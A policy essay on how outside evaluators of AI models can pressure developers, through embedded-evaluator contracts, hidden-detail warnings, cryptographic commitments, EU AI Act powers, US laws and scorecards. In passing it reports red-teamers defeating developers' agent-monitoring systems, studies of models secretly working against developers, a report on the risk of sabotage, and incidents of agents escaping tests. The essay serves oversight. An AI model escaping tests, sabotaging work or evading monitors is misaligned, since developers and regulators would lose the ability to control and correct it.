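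Such reports describe publicly what kind of thing the models did, but the institute restricts its elicitation methods and full records to staff who need them. An evaluator would want to separate the safe and dangerous parts of a finding in roughly this way anyway, and the institute's reports show that this can be done for behaviour as well as for capabilities.

As a state body, the institute can presumably also brief ministers and security officials on what it does not publish. A developer that persuades it to leave something out keeps that information only from the public, while an omission by METR keeps it from nearly everyone who might act on it. The institute's private warnings may therefore carry more weight than METR's, if officials want to act on them. The institute also has reason to protect its access, so it is not fully independent of the developers either.

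### What developers changed

The gpt-oss review is the best-documented case of a developer responding to an outside evaluator. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, so someone might train it further for harmful purposes. To find out how dangerous this could make the model, OpenAI trained it that way itself and tested it in biology and cybersecurity. METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as urgent.

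OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR's own table counts eight, perhaps because METR scored the recommendation on criteria as only partly addressed.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more out of the model in tests | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the danger | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

Several of the changes improved the tests. METR was particularly concerned with ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions, and asked for extra checks. An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result might matter a great deal. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version. It also trained the model on laboratory instructions containing deliberate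 errors to prepare it better for the test.

OpenAI did not publish criteria for when a model's capabilities count as "High", the level at which its safety rules treat them as dangerous. It first told METR that it made such decisions by a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but would not disclose them. The recommendation to publish criteria could have constrained OpenAI most, because an evaluator who found a score above a published threshold could have publicly asked why the release was going ahead.

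The figure of nine out of 17 is a poor measure of METR's leverage, because OpenAI had invited the review and accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI was therefore already willing to make changes of this size, and METR told it which ones to make. Other outside reviewers also made recommendations, so METR may not have been the only source of some changes. The review probably improved OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model, and there is no sign that the review altered that decision.

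Anthropic has revised its arguments after outside criticism. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR reviewed it, received a revised version on 3 March, and reviewed that too. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. METR was blunter about another Anthropic report from the same month, which argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

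METR's criticism probably caused these revisions, since they closely followed its reading of the reports. But Anthropic was correcting the case for a model it had already released, and improving an argument is far less of a burden than delaying a release. The corrections also didn't settle the underlying disagreement, since in November METR again objected to what the next Risk Report said about automated research.

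Outsiders have also found flaws that a developer can repair in the usual way. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. A company has good reason to fix such weaknesses without being threatened, because it relies on the systems itself.

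There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying or withdrawing a model because of an outside evaluator's finding. The closest is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. The investigators gave OpenAI two private reports before it announced its pause in training, and those reports may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI already knew about the attack, and it listed the attack and its own tests of Astra among its reasons for the pause. The investigators published on 26 August, after the announcement.

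A private warning may have delayed some other release without anyone outside hearing of it. Successful threats are hard to observe with software too, but nobody has kept a record like Project Zero's for AI. As a partial remedy, METR suggested in a note to its gpt-oss review that developers show their risk thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. Anyone could then see whether a result should have changed the developer's plans, and whether it did.

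### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the leading AI companies with access like that of employees. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

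Agreeing on contracts proved harder than agreeing on the principle. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company staff watch evaluators work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This restriction might protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on a single company and less able to compare it with others.

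Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over full reports. One source said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

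The pledges may have helped bring this about. Amodei had publicly promised that evaluators would be free of editorial control, so a contract that restored that control would have embarrassed Anthropic once anyone saw it. More than 200 researchers had also signed an open letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. METR was in a stronger position too, because Amodei's essay had named it as a suitable evaluator, which would have made its refusal hard to explain. None of this proves what changed Anthropic's mind. The talks had shifted before Reuters published its story, but the company may have known that reporters were asking questions.

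Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, with different rights to publish.

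OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and it plans two public reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms, which the table compares with Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Evaluator | Can the company block a report? | What it can remove |
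|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level | SecureBio | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Anything, in effect |
| Anthropic, second level | None named | No | Some information, but the evaluator can object publicly |
| Anthropic, third level | METR | No | Narrowly defined information, but METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI, first phase | Apollo | Apollo says it will publish two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

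METR has a published right to report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. It can also publicly object to a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a large change from the 20 October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed altogether.

SecureBio, which works on the danger in the invented case, is in a much weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. If it found that a model could help someone make a weapon and Anthropic disagreed, it could not credibly threaten to release even a short public statement. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader rights after this review. Anthropic has some reason to be careful with a new partner in a field where a leaked detail could do great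 harm, but letting SecureBio announce that a capability exists, and roughly how strong it is, would involve little of that risk.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and stray remarks, which are poor evidence. But it may also make the most damaging findings the hardest to publish, because an evaluator who wants to find out what managers knew, and when, will often have to rely on what people say.

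thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each organisation the access that its particular study needs, which is less than an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leading companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not say how it should work.

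The companies also haven't settled who should pay evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), published in The Next Web, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that depends on such contracts for its income has more to lose from an unwelcome report than METR does.

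None of the reported terms gives an evaluator a say in whether a company releases a model, or a date after which it may publish its findings. An evaluator that wants to affect a release needs to be able to speak publicly before it happens. METR's reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the same day as the models, which was useful to customers but too late to put pressure on the developers. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow "timely publication" of assessments. If a contract defined "timely" as, for example, 30 days after the evaluator delivers its findings, METR would have something like Project Zero's deadline, although Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement.

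## Other means of pressure open to evaluators

An evaluator that cannot delay a release or set a date for publishing its findings needs another threat, preferably one that doesn't reveal its method. It can issue a warning without details, withhold its approval, go to a regulator, or appeal to the developer's potential customers and investors.

The table compares these means of pressure by the conditions that a threat to publish has to meet. It leaves out whether the developer has a remedy, because in every case the developer can restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

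| Means of pressure | Is the evaluator free to use it? | Cost to the developer | Would the evaluator do it? | Does compliance end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without details | If its contract allows | Embarrassment, if people believe it | Probably, since it helps attackers little | Mostly |
| Refusing approval | Usually | Small, unless someone requires the approval | Yes, at some risk to future work | Yes |
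| Telling a regulator | To some extent in Europe, doubtful in the United States | Possibly very large | Probably | Yes, if the regulator accepts the remedy |
| Customers, insurers and investors | If its contract allows | Lost sales or dearer finance | Yes, but others decide what follows | Not reliably |
| Public scorecard | Yes, if it uses public information | A poor showing against rivals | Yes | At the next edition |

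### Warnings without details

An evaluator can announce that a capability exists and roughly how strong it is. Or it can say only that it sent a developer a serious report on a certain date and has had no proper answer, which gives an attacker no information about the model. Both statements resemble the warning that, in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, hurts the vendor but not its users.

TippingPoint published a list of slow software vendors, and Cline answered Mindgard within a day of its appeal on LinkedIn. Nobody seems to keep a similar list for dangerous capabilities, perhaps partly because developers do answer the evaluators they have invited. METR and Anthropic have argued over whether an answer was good enough, but a public disagreement is less damning than a failure to respond. Publicizing a developer's failure to respond would be more useful to uninvited researchers, such as those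 whose reports of jailbreaks produced no result.

A warning without details is hard to check. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion depends on facts it leaves out. He doesn't mean it as an insult, since the practice can protect real secrets. He distinguishes it from reporting a plain fact that readers cannot verify. If an evaluator publishes that 18 of 40 novices finished a task with a model's help, readers have to trust it not to lie, but if it publishes only that the model is dangerous, they have to trust its judgment as well. Evaluators should therefore publish the score where they safely can.

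A cryptographic commitment could help a little. The evaluator puts its report through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the document can compute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same one. If m is the report and r a long random number, the evaluator publishes

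c = H(r, m)

on the day it sends the report to the developer. The random number stops people from guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that the message was either "crossed the threshold" or "did not cross" could hash both and see which one matched. When the evaluator later releases r and m, anyone can confirm that it wrote those words by that date.

The evaluator could also make separate commitments for the score, the elicitation method and the transcripts. It could then reveal only the score, or show the transcripts privately to a government expert, who could check that nobody had altered them.

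A cryptographic commitment to a report proves only the report's date and wording. An evaluator can commit to a false report as easily as to a true one. It could even commit to two opposite reports and reveal whichever suited it, unless it kept a public, numbered list of its commitments. The technique is most useful in a later dispute about who knew what. If the developer released the model and somebody misused it, the evaluator could use the commitment and a signed receipt to prove that the developer had the warning beforehand. The developer's lawyers would probably consider this when the receipt was signed, so the commitment might exert some pressure while the finding was still secret. However, the evaluator's contract would have to allow it to reveal the report, and there seems to be no public case of an AI evaluator using a commitment in this way.

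A second evaluator can provide evidence that the finding is true. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that an evaluator's test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so an alarm is correct only 47 per cent of the time. If a second evaluator has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, both will flag 64 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so a double alarm is correct 88 per cent of the time. But if both used the same questions and the same faulty answer key, their mistakes would not be independent, and the second alarm would add very little.

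The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, recommends that outsiders repeat tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. It says this often reveals errors in the original test or shows that a small change in a prompt alters the result. The recommendation is about developers' own tests, but one evaluator could also check another's work this way. Exact repetition requires nearly the same model and full notes on the original procedure, and even then a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A second evaluator that uses its own method avoids copying the first one's mistakes, but if it finds nothing, it may just have been worse at eliciting the capability.

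Before release, the second evaluator would also need the developer's permission. If the developer refused, the first evaluator could at least report the refusal as well.

A true warning does the public little harm, apart from the risk that rivals will hurry to catch up, but a false one could waste the time of hospitals or network administrators and make them slower to act on the next warning.

### Refusing approval

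An evaluator can decline to endorse a developer's safety claims, list what it was unable to test, or leave the project and explain why. None of these steps helps an attacker. Company auditors have a lot of this kind of power, because a listed company has to publish audited accounts and investors worry if its auditor objects to them or resigns.

AI developers have mostly not needed anyone's approval to release a model. When o1 was recent, Leicht noted that no jurisdiction required new models to achieve particular evaluation results before release. He added that evaluators rarely recommended for or against a release, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer had ignored them. He wanted evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release, made either by the evaluators or by another body that combined their results.

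METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss resembles an auditor's note that some of the books were missing. Anthropic made the redactions anyway, presumably because no customer or law required it to satisfy METR. An evaluator that quietly leaves a project has even less effect, since people may never learn that it was involved. To use withdrawal as a threat, an evaluator would need a contract that let it announce both that it had started work and that it had stopped.

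A developer can also look for a more agreeable evaluator. A reader commenting on Buck's post recalled Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and, in the reader's account, stayed quiet because it could not afford to lose such a large client. Enron needed an auditor's approval, but this requirement did not help because the auditor depended on Enron's business. Requiring approval works better if someone other than the developer chooses or pays the evaluator.

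On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for an external auditor at each company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If an auditor objected to a model, the company could release it anyway and suffer only embarrassment. Illinois will make audits a legal duty from 2028. How much power that gives auditors will depend on the consequences of an unfavourable report. A developer would have a reason to satisfy the auditor first if such a report could lose it customers or lead to a penalty, but could live with the report if it only had to show that it had been audited.

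### Europe's powers over AI models

The European Union has given much stronger powers to a public body, the European Commission's AI Office. On 2 August 2026 the office began enforcing the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must address "systemic risks", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

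If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can take several steps:

1. It can demand information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the rest, and a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined.
2. It can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to require access to the model, including its source code.
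3. It can request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these include safeguards, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. It can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer with annual sales of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million, and might still prefer that to holding back its best model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects orders to correct a problem to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could do more harm than a fine.

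Article 93 also provides the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needed. If a developer offers to add safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer can therefore know in advance what will end the case, a guarantee that an evaluator threatening bad publicity can't give.

The Commission began using these powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, many of the requests concerned copyright and training data, but others covered security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the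 Commission said in September it was building secure environments to test advanced models itself.

In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This suggests that a public warning can reach a regulator even when the evaluator has no formal way to complain.

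By early December the Commission had only asked for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. There is no sign yet that it has made a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model goes on sale. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the escapes. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption is broad, the Commission's powers will be weakest while the developer can still delay a release, which is when an evaluator would most want to use them.

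### Can an evaluator go to the AI Office?

An outside evaluator has no simple way to start a case. As Help Net Security explains, the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model makers. The European Commission accepts formal complaints about those duties from "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model, but an evaluator that only tests models does not qualify as one.

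The AI Office's whistleblower tool is more promising. It accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer, and *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors as well as employees. The staff of an evaluator under contract to a developer would seem to qualify, but a researcher who tests a public model uninvited probably would not.

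A confidentiality agreement may not prevent such a report. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), the EU's whistleblower protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. People who report a breach do not violate a duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary to reveal the breach. The European Parliament's summary of the whistleblower directive adds that no agreement can waive or limit these rights.

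However, this protection covers only breaches of the law, and a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. A developer that has assessed the capability and added reasonable safeguards may be complying with the Act even if an evaluator thinks the safeguards are too weak. The protection also comes from European law, while METR and the leading developers are American, so an evaluator could not be sure that an American court would take the same view of its contract. Anonymity would not help much either if only a team of six had seen the evidence.

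An evaluator that was free to share its evidence could also try to persuade the Act's scientific panel to issue a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a body of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. They can issue an alert if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk. At least a simple majority of members has to agree, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled, according to the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

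Even then, the Commission does not have to act. The European Commission's *Article 90* says that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and the articles on evaluations and requests for changes use the same word. The AI Office also has limited staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

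An evaluator cannot guarantee that its report will lead to a penalty, but the report can make one more likely. If it raises the chance of a €600 million fine by two percentage points, it adds €12 million to the developer's expected costs. That may be enough to persuade the developer to build a better filter, though probably not to stop a release.

This form of pressure also has drawbacks for the public. European users may lose a useful model, or a developer may decide not to offer it in Europe. But the evaluator can give its evidence to officials in private, so attackers need not learn anything from it.

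### Reporting to American authorities

American states have given their authorities less power over a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports. A worrying test result would not normally count as an incident, since the law mostly defines incidents as actual harm or loss of control. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

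The California law bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who assess these risks from warning the attorney general about a serious danger. It does not seem to protect an outside evaluator's staff in the same way. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on developers to report incidents. Neither law seems to oblige officials to act on an evaluator's warning. Illinois will require developers to undergo outside audits, but that requirement alone does not free auditors to report their findings to the state or oblige the state to respond.

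In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed a federal system for reporting AI capabilities that can serve both attack and defence, based loosely on the one for software flaws. A finder, which could be a developer, an evaluator under contract or an independent researcher, would report to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", such as health agencies, security agencies and companies that make DNA. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that about 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

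O'Brien and colleagues found several reasons why evaluators might stay silent. Many evaluators working for developers had signed confidentiality agreements and had no whistleblower protection. No office had the job of receiving voluntary reports. Evaluators and developers had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding was. Even checking a result could be risky, because someone who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might break laws on handling them. They worried that people with nowhere safe to report their findings would publish too early and alert attackers.

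At the time, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report some test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even before that, O'Brien and colleagues thought the order's legal basis was too weak for a permanent system and wanted Congress to pass a law.

In one example, a developer finds during training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result, and officials then use the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

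This system would protect the public better than it would pressure a developer. In the example, the developer reports its own finding and cooperates throughout. O'Brien and colleagues also want to assure companies that sharing results will not bring penalties or damage their reputations. That assurance would probably produce more reports, but it would remove two of the consequences that might make a reluctant developer change its plans. CERT had the same problem in the early 1990s, when vendors could trust it with a report and had little reason to hurry. A coordinator could keep the assurance for developers that report promptly and withdraw it from those that ignore a confirmed danger.

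The proposal would still help an evaluator if the developer refused to listen. If the law protected the evaluator's report, hospitals and network operators could begin to prepare without the developer's consent.

### Customers, insurers, investors and rivals

A company that builds products on a model can switch to a competitor, and in Europe it can also make the formal complaint that an evaluator cannot. An evaluator's public warning might therefore put pressure on a developer by worrying its customers. Large buyers, such as banks and governments, could refuse to buy a model unless an independent evaluator had tested it, and the developer would then lose sales if the evaluator refused to approve the model. But it is hard to find a public example of a large customer leaving a developer because of an evaluator's finding about a dangerous capability. Many customers are more likely to notice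 when a safeguard blocks their work than when it prevents a rare disaster.

Insurers have a reason to read evaluations because they pay for some of the damage. They could charge more for a model with weak safeguards or refuse to cover it. This may work for hacking, which produces frequent claims of a manageable size. But insurance makes a developer bear more of the harm it causes only if someone can claim for that harm, so it works less well for a biological attack, where losses could exceed any policy and most victims would have no contract with the developer.

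The software vendors in Telang and Wattal's study lost market value when their flaws were publicised, but investors may welcome news that an AI model has a dangerous capability. They are more likely to worry about an incident that brings lawsuits, or a finding that the company misled people. A company preparing to sell shares is especially exposed because it has to describe its risks to buyers. Even so, Anthropic allowed METR to publish its criticisms in November, shortly before a planned share sale.

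Rival developers could advertise their safeguards, as car makers advertise crash test results, but only if those safeguards are better. Cursor's rivals had the same weakness, so they had little to gain from publicity about it. Rivals could also warn one another privately or help confirm a result. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers hesitated to exchange test results because they feared losing trade secrets and were unsure whether competition law allowed it.

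### Scorecards

Published comparisons of developers already include AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. They rely mainly on public information, so a developer can't stop them by refusing access. A developer that improves its practices can raise its score in the next edition.

Buck thinks comparing companies is useful for making them behave better. It is less useful to an evaluator that needs private information, because a developer has more to lose by sharing that information if the result will appear beside a rival's. METR made this tradeoff in its joint report on four companies, where it avoided inviting comparisons between them.

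Scorers also have to decide how to rate companies that disclose little. Suppose a developer's security deserves three out of ten. If the scorer gives secretive companies a best guess of six, the developer will keep quiet. If the scorer gives them zero, the developer has a reason to disclose, but a secretive company with excellent security will also get zero, and its staff will know the score is wrong. Buck says this happened to AI Lab Watch. It first marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the scorecard less credible. Scoring safety and openness separately would avoid part of the problem.

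Nobody seems to have measured whether a scorecard has changed what a developer does. Accurate scores do little harm to the public, but scores that reward what is easy to count may lead developers to write longer safety documents without making their models safer.

### The case against more leverage

A developer may stop inviting an evaluator it fears. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to decide when and how deeply to involve them. The public might be worse off if an evaluator pressed too hard and lost its access than if it stayed polite and sometimes got a test improved.

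Some evaluators have less to lose than others if developers cut ties with them. Buck says that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be a pity but would not threaten its existence. Groups that work from public evidence or test downloadable models have even less to lose, but they also get less information, and usually get it later.

The best reply to this worry is to make access compulsory. Until August 2026, even the European Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Pisonero Hernández. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission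 can now set a date for access and fine a developer that refuses. The detailed rules, which cover how the Commission chooses independent experts, took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

An expert appointed this way doesn't need the developer's invitation and so can be blunt without fear of not being invited back. However, the right belongs to the Commission, so METR or SecureBio would benefit only if the Commission appointed them. Compulsory access may also be less informative than willing help, because a developer can hand over a model and its code without volunteering why a test might mislead. METR has relied on companies to explain this.

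Compulsory access does not address the worry that evaluators will exaggerate. Leicht points out that frightening results attract attention from journalists and online, and that a model misbehaving in 1 per cent of trials makes almost as good a headline as one misbehaving in 50 per cent. He also notes that some funders of evaluators also fund groups that campaign for laws requiring evaluations. Critics can therefore say that evaluators benefit from alarm, which gives developers an easy reply to a finding even when it is true.

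More leverage would also make honest mistakes more harmful. In the invented example of 1,000 models, if every alarm led to withdrawal, developers would withdraw 90 safe models to stop 80 dangerous ones. That might be acceptable if the danger were mass death, but not for lesser harms. Evaluators could reduce such mistakes by stating in advance what score would count as dangerous, and by asking for a second test before demanding withdrawal. After the first test, they could reasonably ask for a safeguard that is easy to add.
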